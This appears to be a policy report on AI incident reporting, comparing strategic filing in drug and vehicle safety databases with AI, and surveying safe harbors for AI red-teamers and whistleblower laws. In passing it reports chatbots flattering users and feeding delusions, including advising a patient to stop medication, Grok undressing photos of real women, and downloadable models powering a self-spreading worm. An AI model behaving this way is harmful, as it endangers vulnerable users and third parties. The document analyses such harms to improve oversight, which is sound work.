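Tenofovir still passed all four tests after lawyers' reports were filtered out. The filter removes only reports that list the filer's occupation as lawyer. Of the 1,090 tenofovir cases that remained, professionals had filed just 148. Reports that law firms solicit also reach the database as consumer reports or with the occupation left blank, so the number of reports coded as coming from lawyers is a minimum for the size of a campaign.

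Keeping only reports from professionals removes the disguised reports, but also those of every patient who filed without prompting. Twelve signals disappeared, and some may have been real. All 22 cases for glutamine, a treatment for sickle-cell disease, came from consumers, so the filter deleted the signal without testing it. That signal may well be misleading anyway, because sickle-cell disease itself causes bone death. Voxelotor, another drug for the disease, showed no excess once Qi and colleagues compared it only with other reports on sickle-cell patients. Unlike the filter, which only sorts reports by who filed them, that comparison helps separate the drug's effect from the disease's.

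The tenofovir signal may be real but exaggerated. In the Canadian and Japanese databases, where lawyers have filed almost no reports of bone death, the ratios were 6.24 and 10.5. The Canadian figure rests on three cases, so it could easily be far off. HIV infection also raises the risk of bone death, and among Japanese reports on HIV patients the ratio fell to 2.75. Restricting the American data to HIV patients still gave 27.5, because the patients whom law firms had recruited also had HIV. Qi and colleagues don't rule out a modest real link.

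The lawyers' reports could all be true. A man with HIV who took tenofovir and lost part of his hip could truthfully report both facts. The ratio is misleading because law firms searched harder for people like him than anyone did for people on other drugs.

Large numbers of reports on a few drugs also hide signals for other drugs by raising the background level. Qi and colleagues tested this with 34 drugs that have no plausible connection to bone death, such as antihistamines. Their ratios should have been about 1, but the median was 0.16. It rose to 0.38 after the team removed reports on the HIV drugs in litigation and on a group of bone drugs that mostly affect the jaw. Signals then appeared for another 43 drug names, although the patients' illnesses or other treatments probably explain most of them.

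The effect is smaller across the database as a whole. Brennan (2019) reports in *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* that two officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compared 209,198 signals with and without the reports they linked to litigation. About 90% appeared either way, and another 4% appeared only after the officials removed those reports. Kidney problems were the most common signals in that 4%. Rogers, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Lawyer-Submitted Reports on Signals of Disproportional Reporting*, looked at two drugs that were the subject of lawsuits over other harms. For the acne drug isotretinoin, lawyers' reports raised a similar measure of its known link to birth defects from 2.9 to 3.3 in 2006 and lowered it from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2013, but the signal was detectable throughout.

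### Hair loss that doctors expect

Reports on docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, show much the same gap between types of filer. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* (Yajima and Uesawa, 2026) gives a reporting odds ratio for hair loss of 58.31 in all reports and 3.68 in professionals' reports. Consumers filed 14,148 of the docetaxel reports and lawyers filed 14,720. Reports from both groups rose sharply after late 2016, around the start of mass litigation over permanent hair loss, while the number from professionals stayed fairly steady.

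In this case the professionals' figure is also doubtful. Doctors expect hair lost during chemotherapy to grow back, so they have little reason to report the loss. The people suing said theirs had not grown back. Studies that followed patients have found lasting hair loss after docetaxel, and one found it was more common than after paclitaxel, a related drug. Most of the reports in the database carry the plain code "alopecia", which doesn't distinguish temporary hair loss from permanent.

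Professionals also have their own reporting habits. They filed 1,408 hair-loss reports about docetaxel and 11,863 about methotrexate, an arthritis drug whose effect on hair is usually reversible. Yajima and Uesawa suggest that arthritis specialists may report more systematically because they see the same patients for years. So although 58 is almost certainly too high, 3.7 could be too low. Neither figure measures how often docetaxel causes permanent hair loss.

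Sometimes the lawyers' reports point to a real danger. *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that lawyers filed 49.2% of the reports it tabulated on the bladder drug. The strongest signal was for damage to the retina, and observational studies have also linked long-term use to retinal damage that threatens sight. Among reports with usable dates, half the reactions began more than four and a half years after the patient started taking the drug. A doctor could easily miss the connection after that long, while a lawyer with hundreds of clients would see many similar cases.

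Similarly, engineers who expect every chatbot to flatter people a little may not think the flattery worth reporting, but a family that has watched it feed a delusion probably would.

### Two bets against a manufacturer

An investor's alarm is usually a single detailed claim, which experts can check directly. In September 2019 Brian Sparks, a California investment adviser, wrote to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, about Tesla cars that suddenly accelerated. He didn't give his name and address, so the agency did not accept the letter as a formal petition. He filed a valid petition on December 19 and asked for a recall.

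NHTSA opened a review on January 13, 2020, according to its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021). Sparks kept adding to his petition until he had cited 232 owners' complaints, 203 of which reported crashes. Investigators reviewed those crashes and 14 others, and examined vehicle data or video from 118 of them. In 97% of the sudden-acceleration crashes with such evidence, the driver had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down, and in 90% the driver had not braked. The investigators concluded that drivers had mistaken the accelerator for the brake, and NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021.

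Sparks had shorted Tesla's stock when he filed, so he would profit if the price fell. He told Krisher, in *US safety agency rejects petition to recall Tesla vehicles*, that this wasn't his reason for filing. He said an acquaintance's Tesla had accelerated unexpectedly and she couldn't get help from the company. He accepted the agency's finding.

NHTSA did not mention Sparks's bet in its decision, and knowing about it would hardly have helped, because investigators could compare each claim with the car's own records. The agency denied the petition on that evidence. Much of it came from Tesla, which presumably had far more money at stake than Sparks did. If the agency had excluded every source with a financial interest, it would have lost its best data.

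The review still uncovered an error in Tesla's crash reports. Sparks had submitted an engineer's paper that blamed a faulty brake-light switch. The engineer had relied on a crash report from a Model 3, and the investigators found that such reports showed speeding up as slowing down and vice versa. Tesla confirmed the error and said it had since corrected it. A later petitioner argued that the design of Tesla's controls makes drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2026) rejected that argument too.

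In August 2016 another investor, the firm Muddy Waters, announced that attackers could hack heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, a claim that turned out to be largely right. It disclosed that it had bet against St. Jude's shares, according to RAPS, a body for regulatory professionals. The shares fell by as much as 10% that day. The security firm MedSec had found the flaws, and Muddy Waters agreed to pay it a fee and a percentage of the profits, according to DOTmed.

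University of Michigan researchers reviewed the Muddy Waters report on St. Jude's pacemakers and said it did not prove that the flaws existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). St. Jude denied the flaws and sued (NetSec.news, *FDA Confirms Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Medical Devices*). In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that a hacker could get into the devices remotely, though Fortune (2017) reported that the agency knew of no patient who had been harmed. Muddy Waters had also predicted recalls, and in August 2017 the FDA announced one for about 465,000 of the pacemakers, which needed a software update to protect them from hackers.

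The bet affected when and how the news came out. MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters three months before publication, and critics accused the two firms of withholding the findings from St. Jude for profit. St. Jude did not release its first security update, for the home monitors that communicate with the implants, until January, so patients had no fix for more than four months after the public learned that the devices were open to attack. A security executive quoted by Healthcare Dive thought it unfair to single out St. Jude, because an industry-wide review would probably find similar problems at 80% of device makers. Even a true report about one company can mislead people about whether its competitors' products are any safer.

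### Reports that people keep to themselves

Withheld reports are the hardest form of strategic filing to measure because they leave no record to count. In the Firestone tire case, even the contents of the database were disputed. In 2001 The New York Times wrote that lawyers suing over the tires had not reported their cases to NHTSA, and that Ford engineers who checked the agency's complaint database in 1999 found it almost empty and were wrongly reassured. Strategic Safety, a consultancy mentioned in the article, replied that the database was far from empty (The Auto Channel, *Strategic Safety Clarifies the New York Times Article*, 2001).

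Whichever account is right, the lawsuits did keep information out of public view. CBS News reported that court orders sealed internal Firestone documents in the case of a mother whose son had died. But a Houston television station, KHOU, heard about treads peeling off tires from a lawyer with a pending case. According to Poynter (2002), the station then collected information about 20 crashes and 30 deaths, although many of the families had settled and could not discuss the details. A lawyer may have good reason to publicize a case while it is pending and to stay silent once the client has been paid.

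AI companies also have reasons not to report incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's RAISE Act gives some of those it affects an incentive to avoid reporting. It recommends making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for documenting and minimizing conflicts of interest. It also calls for reports from companies throughout the supply chain, because developers can't see what happens to a model once others download and run it. Reporting would then depend more on businesses like the study-help firm, which may be the only ones with logs and would rather not publicize what is in them.

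### Who could gain from the ChatGPT alarm

Several interested parties could report that ChatGPT feeds delusions, and most would know something that a reviewer needs.

| Filer | Evidence it may hold | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Results of the same test on several companies' models | Reports ChatGPT's flaw but not its own model's |
| Business customer, such as the study-help firm | Logs of thousands of conversations | Stays silent, or blames the model for a fault in its own instructions |
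| Plaintiffs' lawyer | Transcripts, medical records and internal company documents | Recruits reports about one product, then settles in confidence |
| Campaign group | Repeated tests and members' stories | Sends many similar reports and picks the worst conversations |
| Investor | Research that nobody else would pay for | Chooses the date that suits the bet |
| OpenAI | Almost all the logs | Reports too little, or describes incidents as minor |

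A registry that compares products would be especially vulnerable to mass campaigns. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 reports on a small companion chatbot describe delusions, compared with 200 of 10,000 on all other chatbots. The reporting odds ratio for the small chatbot is (40/960)/(200/9,800), or about 2, which is high enough to investigate. A law firm then recruits 800 people to report delusions from ChatGPT. The small chatbot's ratio falls to (40/960)/(1,000/9,800), or about 0.4, so it now looks safer than average even though its users are in as much danger as before.

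### Whether to turn interested filers away

Excluding filers with something to gain makes most sense for a channel that publishes counts without checking individual reports. A single law firm can file enough reports to create one signal and hide another, and it could then cite the total to a jury as independent evidence. Exclusion would also save reviewers from reading hundreds of near-identical accounts and stop companies from using a regulator to burden competitors with investigations.

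A motive to report something doesn't make it false. Muddy Waters had a larger stake in its alarm than the Michigan researchers had in their doubts, but the FDA confirmed the flaws. People with no stake also tend to know less. Allan Brooks's transcript would be just as informative if he sued OpenAI, but a rule against litigants would then deny him standing. Bounty hunters openly work for money, and developers pay them because their findings are useful.

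An exclusion rule would also be easy to evade. A law firm that could not file under its own name could have its clients file as ordinary users, much as solicited reports already reach the drug database through the consumer channel. The registry would receive the same reports without the label that helps analysts spot them.

Conflict-of-interest rules are more useful for the people who judge reports than for those who file them. Courts hear witnesses who have a stake in the case but replace judges who do. The EU's scientific panel on AI applies the stricter standard to its members because they decide whether to issue an alert as well as supplying evidence for it. Someone who only files a report decides nothing, so a reporting channel can be open to people who would never be appointed as reviewers. NHTSA, for example, reviewed a law firm's petitions about Firestone's Steeltex tires and denied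 them (NHTSA's *Denial of Tire Defect Petitions*).

### Remedies short of exclusion

The simplest remedy is to ask filers to declare any lawsuit, competing product, investment or payment connected with the report. The form should also ask whether anyone requested the report or helped to write it. The US drug database records the filer's occupation, but a patient recruited by a law firm can truthfully answer "consumer", so asking only about occupation misses many of the reports in a campaign. Some filers will lie, and a reviewer who reads a declaration may dismiss a good report because of it. A channel could reduce the risk of dismissal by showing the reviewer the evidence first.

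Declarations are most useful when analysts use them to separate interested filers from the rest, as drug regulators can separate patients from professionals. A wide gap between the two groups' ratios should prompt an investigation, since the higher figure could reflect a real harm and deleting it would hide that. Tenofovir and docetaxel both showed a drop of more than 90% in professionals' reports, but doctors' habits may explain part of the drop for docetaxel. Analysts can learn more by comparing the figures with those from a place or period that the campaign didn't reach, as Qi and colleagues did with Canada and Japan. For a chatbot, they might use reports from before the first lawsuit made the news.

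The method has limits in a small registry. Dividing the FTC's 93 complaints about ChatGPT into groups would leave only a few in each. AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of health professionals, because staff may own shares in the company and outside researchers may depend on it for funding or access to models.

Duplicate reports call for a different remedy, which is to link them. A single patient's case can enter the drug database under several numbers if the patient, a lawyer and the manufacturer all file. Qi and colleagues matched reports by drug, patient's sex, country and the dates on which treatment and illness began, and removed 1,215 of 12,392 records from one analysis. However, two different patients can match by chance, and a mistyped date can hide a real duplicate. Chatbot conversations should be easier to match if the product gives each one an identifier that the filer can copy.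 Linking is better than deleting because the second report may contain something the first left out. Linking does not address mass campaigns, in which the filers are different people.

Penalties make sense for invented evidence, such as a forged transcript, which a developer could often expose by searching its logs. They must apply only to people who knew that what they filed was false. The engineer who blamed Tesla's brake-light switch was wrong partly because he trusted a crash report that showed acceleration backward. Penalizing errors would have punished him for Tesla's mistake, and it would deter people like the mother in Utah, who can't prove that a chatbot worsened her son's illness. Penalties also can't be applied to an investor who times a true report for profit or a business that withholds a report it has no duty to file.

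All of these remedies work better if the recipient knows who is filing. It can then ask follow-up questions, notice when one person is using several accounts, and pursue a forger. The public rarely needs the name, so the recipient could publish the kind of filer and any declared interest but withhold the name. Anonymous reports can still be valuable. NHTSA refused to treat Sparks's unsigned letter as a petition, but later included the letter's 110 incidents in its analysis. An AI channel could accept unsigned reports as information from the start and require a name only for formal requests that oblige it to investigate.

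Confidentiality protects a filer less when the report goes to the company it accuses. The study-help firm might not mind a regulator knowing its name, but would have good reason to hide it from OpenAI, which supplies its model. An independent body could withhold the name and pass on the evidence, if it first removed details from the logs that would identify the firm.

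## Legal protection for outside researchers and for staff

Withholding a filer's name protects her only if the company she accuses can't work out who she is. A researcher who tests ChatGPT from her own account appears in OpenAI's logs before she files anything. To check the alarm about delusions, she would have to pose as a user who is losing touch with reality. Catching a rare behavior can take about 300 conversations, so she would probably write a script to run them and collect the replies, which the developer's terms of service may forbid. A right to file is of little use to her if she can lose her account or be taken to court for the testing behind her report.

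The mother in Utah and Allan Brooks faced no such risk, because they used the product as ordinary users. Legal protection matters mostly to people who deliberately look for flaws and to people who learn of them at work.

### What an outside researcher risks

The most likely penalty for outside researchers is losing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's co-authors, without warning or explanation after he showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made opening a new account expensive and inconvenient.

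Fear of a ban also affects what people study. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder tests, such as text instead of images, or shared findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account. These were informal conversations among people who had done the research anyway and wanted better access. They can't show how many others gave up, though some probably did.

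Lawsuits are rarer but more frightening. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds their authorized access. Courts haven't settled whether tricking a chatbot counts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may use a system don't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That helps a researcher who types prompts into her own account, but the Court left open whether a contract can set the limits of access. OpenAI has shown some willingness to allege hacking. Longpre and colleagues note that it accused The New York Times of hacking ChatGPT when it asked a court to dismiss the newspaper's copyright suit.

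Criminal charges under the same law are less likely than they used to be. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and states have their own hacking laws. The policy also covers only testing for security flaws or vulnerabilities, and a chatbot's flattery of someone in crisis isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

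Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, so a developer could argue that a jailbreak violates it. Violating it willfully and for private gain can be a crime. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who rules on exemptions every three years, refused it in October 2024, largely because the obstacles seemed to come from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. If that is right, changing the companies' terms would help researchers more than changing copyright law.

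### Evidence that is illegal to hold

The obvious way to prove that an image generator will produce sexual images of children is to show one, but knowingly possessing such an image is a crime under US federal law, with no exception for research. The law offers a defense to a person who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That may protect someone who came across one by accident, but it doesn't help a researcher who set out to measure how often the model produces them.

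A developer can give up only its own right to sue, so its promise not to sue can't remove all the legal risk of testing models that generate illegal content. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to publish clear guidelines for this testing and, where appropriate, to protect the testers by statute.

The recipient has the same problem as the sender, since its servers store any attached image and its reviewers see it. In the survey behind the FLARE-AI form, Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 existing forms, the AI Incident Database's, gave any guidance on this material. Child-safety experts warned them that a reporting form could end up spreading it.

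A reporting channel can ask for evidence that isn't illegal. Before the upload button, its form should warn people not to upload illegal material. It should also ask for the product, the time and any conversation identifier, so that the developer can find the exchange in its logs. The prompt would help too, but the channel should keep it private because others might use it to get the same output. An outside database that follows these rules can't confirm the flaw independently. The rules also don't help someone who ran a downloaded model at home, because the developer has no log to search. That person would do best to stop testing and contact the authorities.

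### Three proposals and who has adopted them

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. The legal one is that the company won't threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under the hacking law, bring no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. Because the hacking law depends on authorization, declaring the research authorized should also make a prosecution harder to sustain.

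The second promise, called a technical safe harbor, would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, would reinstate those it had wrongly suspended, and would offer a transparent appeal. It would also agree not to limit research on the grounds that the findings might hurt its interests. In return, the researcher would avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

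In March 2025, many of the same people co-wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors. According to the summary by Longpre and Appel, a developer should refrain from legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher broke its rules. This would protect researchers slightly more than the 2024 proposal, under which they would need to be able to justify their conduct in court afterward. The newer paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every company whose system might share the flaw and tell the public after a delay.

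HackerOne (2026) turned part of this into a standard policy, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It launched on January 20 and is available to organizations that run programs on HackerOne's platform.

| Proposal | What it promises | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | No lawsuits over good-faith research; protection from account bans, with appeals | Developers that choose to adopt it | Criminal charges; lawsuits by anyone else |
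| Longpre and Appel, 2025 | No legal action without evidence of a broken rule; a shared center for reports | Developers that choose to adopt it | Criminal charges |
| HackerOne, 2026 | No legal action; limited exemption from terms of service; support if a third party sues | Customers that switch it on, for AI systems they own or control | Any explicit promise to keep accounts open; other companies' systems |

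HackerOne's version includes no promise to keep accounts open. This is a serious gap, because a ban is the penalty researchers are most likely to face. An exemption from the terms implies that the company shouldn't ban a researcher for breaking them, but an automated system may suspend her first, and the policy gives her no way to appeal.

Developers have been slow to adopt any of this. After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. At that time, Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection.

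HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer but doesn't identify any AI developer that has adopted the new terms. HackerOne's older safe harbor, which covers conventional security research, is on by default in new programs, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. Before testing, researchers should check the program's page for a badge showing that the AI safe harbor applies. OpenAI and Google run their bounties elsewhere and would have to write equivalent terms themselves.

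### Drafting a safe harbor

Most of the wording for a new policy already exists. The researcher with the script is a useful test case for that wording because she isn't looking for a security flaw or a bounty.

Legal protection depends first on how good faith is defined. IBM (2025) and HackerOne use nearly the same definition. The researcher must access the system solely to test for or investigate a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety. The words "solely" and "primarily" can lead to arguments about motive. MedSec, which sold its findings about heart devices to an investor, might well have failed this test even though the flaws were real. It would be safer to define good faith by what the researcher does. She would have to use her own accounts or those of people who agreed, and she couldn't experiment on unsuspecting users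 or demand money for silence. GitHub also covers accidental violations, so a researcher wouldn't lose her protection just because a script ran overnight and exceeded a limit.

Protection should begin when testing begins. Some policies protect researchers only once they accept the terms, often when they submit a report, so their earlier testing may not be covered. HackerOne advises against this. Tying protection to a report would also exclude a researcher who ran 300 conversations and found nothing to report, although developers have good reason to want that result too.

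The template by Longpre and colleagues covers any behavior of the AI system, including behavior that the usage policy forbids. HackerOne's AI version covers unintended outputs and attempts to get around safeguards, but adopting it doesn't change which systems a program lists. If a company lists its API but not its phone app, tests on the app may be unprotected. The policy should also say explicitly that research on harmful content is protected even where the bounty doesn't pay for it. Otherwise, researchers will assume that the bounty's exclusions also limit their legal protection.

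Data rules usually require researchers who come across other people's information to stop, report it and delete all copies. This makes sense if a chatbot leaks a stranger's medical file, but not if a user has chosen to share a transcript, as Brooks did with Steven Adler, because the private material is then the evidence. A policy should treat the two cases separately and let the researcher keep what people have given her, provided she stores it securely and removes names before publishing.

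The usual 90 days' notice before publication comes from software security, where an early announcement helps attackers. A jailbreak deserves a similar delay. Reporting that a chatbot feeds users' delusions doesn't help attackers, and it warns families. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, so a researcher who had to wait 90 days would have published long after the update was gone. One could set a long delay for flaws that attackers could exploit and a short one, perhaps a week, for the rest. Flaws that several companies' models share are harder to handle, since a report on one model can expose the others. This is the best argument for the proposed coordination center, which could set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

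Every version protects researchers least against third parties. If the researcher tests the study-help app, a promise from OpenAI doesn't stop the app's maker from suing her. Longpre and colleagues call for "indemnifying" research, but a company that adopted their model text would promise only to make it known that she acted in good faith if someone else sued her, not to pay her lawyer. GitHub has a more practical safeguard. Before it passes the substance of a report to another company, it notifies the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action against her. It gives out her name only with her written permission. An AI developer could do the same when it passes reports to businesses that build on its models, and could write the commitment not to take legal action into their contracts.

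Somebody has to decide whether a researcher kept to the rules. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta said they "reserve final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith", as quoted by Longpre and colleagues. A promise that the company can cancel when it dislikes the findings gives researchers little protection. HackerOne says that neither side should decide alone and that a company may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, it tells them to consult best practices, which is sensible but doesn't settle the dispute. The policy should name an outside reviewer, such as a university or an arbitrator whom both sides accept, and require the company to keep the researcher's account open, or at least preserve its data, until the reviewer rules.

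### Conduct or credentials

Protection under all of these drafts depends on what a person did. The alternative is to protect only people whom the developer or someone else approved in advance, as researcher access programs do.

Developers have a reasonable case for vetting researchers in advance. When someone repeatedly asks a model for help with a pathogen, the logs look the same whether she is a researcher or a terrorist. A conduct rule distinguishes the two only afterward, when the model may already have given a useful answer. Automated safeguards have to act within seconds, which leaves no time to investigate motives. If every suspended user could claim to be a researcher, the company would also have to examine many false claims.

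Vetting also has drawbacks. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing somebody at OpenAI seemed to improve the chances of admission, and that some applicants never got an answer. A company that chooses its own critics will be tempted to choose mild ones. A single word in a conduct rule can also make protection depend on credentials. OpenAI's 2024 wording protected "academic" model safety research, which on a plain reading leaves out Adler, who made his findings as an independent researcher.

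The case for vetting researchers is stronger for exempting their accounts from moderation than for promising not to sue them. A promise not to sue leaves the model's safeguards in place. It applies only after the research has been done and only to people who followed the rules, and actual misuse remains illegal, so a developer gives up very little by offering it to everyone. An exemption from moderation immediately changes what the model will do for that person. Longpre and colleagues accept that exemptions may need advance review. They suggest that universities, public bodies and nonprofits approve researchers, each with its own access keys and responsibility for misuse under them. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies might work with only a few partners or exclude those that criticize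 them.

The researcher with the script wants to see what ChatGPT does for ordinary users, so she doesn't need any safeguard switched off, and an exemption could spoil her results. Research like hers needs only a conduct rule and a quick appeal if the automated system suspends her.

### Staff and contractors

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law gave him little help. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, whereas many of the risks they feared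 weren't yet illegal.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects current and former staff, contractors, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. The whistleblower must have learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. If her employer then dismisses her, it must prove that it had another reason. She may also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

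The directive still protects only reports of breaches, so it does not cover an employee who reports something dangerous but legal. It is also unclear how well it protects many of the people whose reports matter most. For example, an OpenAI tester in San Francisco can send a tip to Brussels, but a European court would have trouble getting her California job back if she were fired for it.

She would have to rely on California's SB 53, which is much narrower. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). These employees may report violations of the act itself, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, with the same high threshold as the act's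 incident reports. SB 53 would not protect an engineer who worked on ChatGPT's memory feature and noticed that it made delusions worse, because neither her job nor her concern would qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers her only if she reports that the company broke a law.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would drop the requirement of a violation. The bill went to a committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own version. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the proposals before voting on them.

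Its main advance is that it protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids what the company is doing. The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. OpenAI's testers would have a fair chance of meeting this standard if they could describe how the model treats people close to a breakdown, but "slightly off" would probably be too vague.

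The bill has a flaw, however, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. As drafted, it protects a report that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, so the employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. In the sycophancy case, OpenAI could have pointed to its formal evaluations and user trial, and a court would have had to decide whether these were appropriate before deciding whether the tester deserved protection. Gitau and colleagues support the bill and campaign for whistleblowers, so they can be expected to look hard for gaps, but the bill's wording supports their criticism on this point.

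Retaliation is usually hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the bill she would have to show only that her objection contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume that any action an employer takes against an employee within 90 days of the employee's report is retaliation. That would help people in her position. It would also give some employees who expect to lose their jobs a reason to file a report first, although the employer could still rebut the presumption.

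An employee who wins would get her job back, with double back pay and compensation. The bill doesn't mention equity, which Kokotajlo stood to lose, and the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. The bill also doesn't mention immigration status, which gives someone on a work visa a strong reason to keep quiet. It covers reports to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress, but not to the public.

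| Person with a warning about a model | EU directive | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who assesses catastrophic risks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Engineer with no such duties | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Independent contractor | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Former employee | Covered | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | Probably covered if the evaluator is a contractor or supplier | Not covered | Not covered against the developer |
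| Independent researcher, user or relative | Generally not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Each law protects a covered person only for certain kinds of reports. The EU directive covers reports of a breach, SB 53 covers reports of a violation of the act or a catastrophic danger, and the federal bill covers reports of a substantial danger or a violation of federal law. A violation of SB 53 itself wouldn't count under the federal bill, because SB 53 is a state law.

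### Evaluators between the two systems

Outside evaluators are organizations that test a developer's models, often before release. Their staff may see that a developer has published only the flattering results or has released a model despite a serious warning. Gitau and colleagues explain that the federal bill does not cover these staff because they work for the evaluator, which often has a partnership with the developer rather than a paid contract. They are neither employees nor contractors of the developer, so they have no claim if it retaliates.

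A safe harbor may not help her either. Those policies cover people who test a public product from outside, but she has access to an unreleased model under a written agreement that probably binds her to confidentiality. She may be less free to speak than the researcher with the script, even though she knows more.

Financial law had the same gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, but the Department of Labor read it so narrowly that over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases ended in dismissal, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors. Gitau and colleagues want to settle in advance who is protected by covering anyone a developer has given access,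 under a written agreement, to a non-public system or related safety information.

Without waiting for Congress, developers could write into each evaluation agreement that the evaluator's staff may take a safety concern to a regulator without breaching confidentiality. But the easiest way for a developer to punish an evaluator is not to invite it back, and a right held by individual employees doesn't prevent that. Gitau and colleagues therefore suggest that the bill protect organizations as well as individuals. Even then, an evaluator would have to show that it lost access because of what it reported, which would be hard because developers are normally free to choose who tests their models.

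## Harms with no victim in a position to complain

An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw usually hasn't been harmed by it. She couldn't use a reporting channel open only to injured people, even if the law fully protected her job, yet for some harms she may be the only person likely to speak up. There are five kinds of harm with no victim in a position to complain.

### Five reasons nobody complains

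Some victims never used the model. In early January 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared undressed. The women hadn't written the prompts, so they had no conversation to report. A woman whose picture circulates in a private group chat may not know that it exists.

Other victims can't report a harm because of what it is doing to them. Allan Brooks couldn't report ChatGPT while he still believed it. The son in Utah was reading that his parents were dangerous, so he was unlikely to ask them for help with a complaint. Young children are in a similar position. In these cases someone else has to notice the harm, and not everyone lives with a relative who would.

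A harm can also be spread so thinly that nobody thinks their share is worth reporting. One bad YouTube recommendation is a trivial annoyance, and Mozilla found a pattern only because volunteers sent in the videos they regretted watching. Hiring software that slightly favors one group would be even harder to catch, since each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection.

Near misses go unreported because people are relieved that no harm was done. If the son in Utah had ignored ChatGPT's advice to stop taking his medication, his mother might never have written to the FTC. Wei and Heim count near misses as AI incidents, but when they wrote in 2025, the term still had no agreed definition.

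Finally, some hazards have hurt nobody yet. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. This hazard has no victim to report it, and developers can't monitor downloaded models.

Missing information may also reveal a hazard. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group didn't need to show that the models were dangerous, because its complaint was that the public couldn't tell whether they were.

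### How the 2026 incidents came to light

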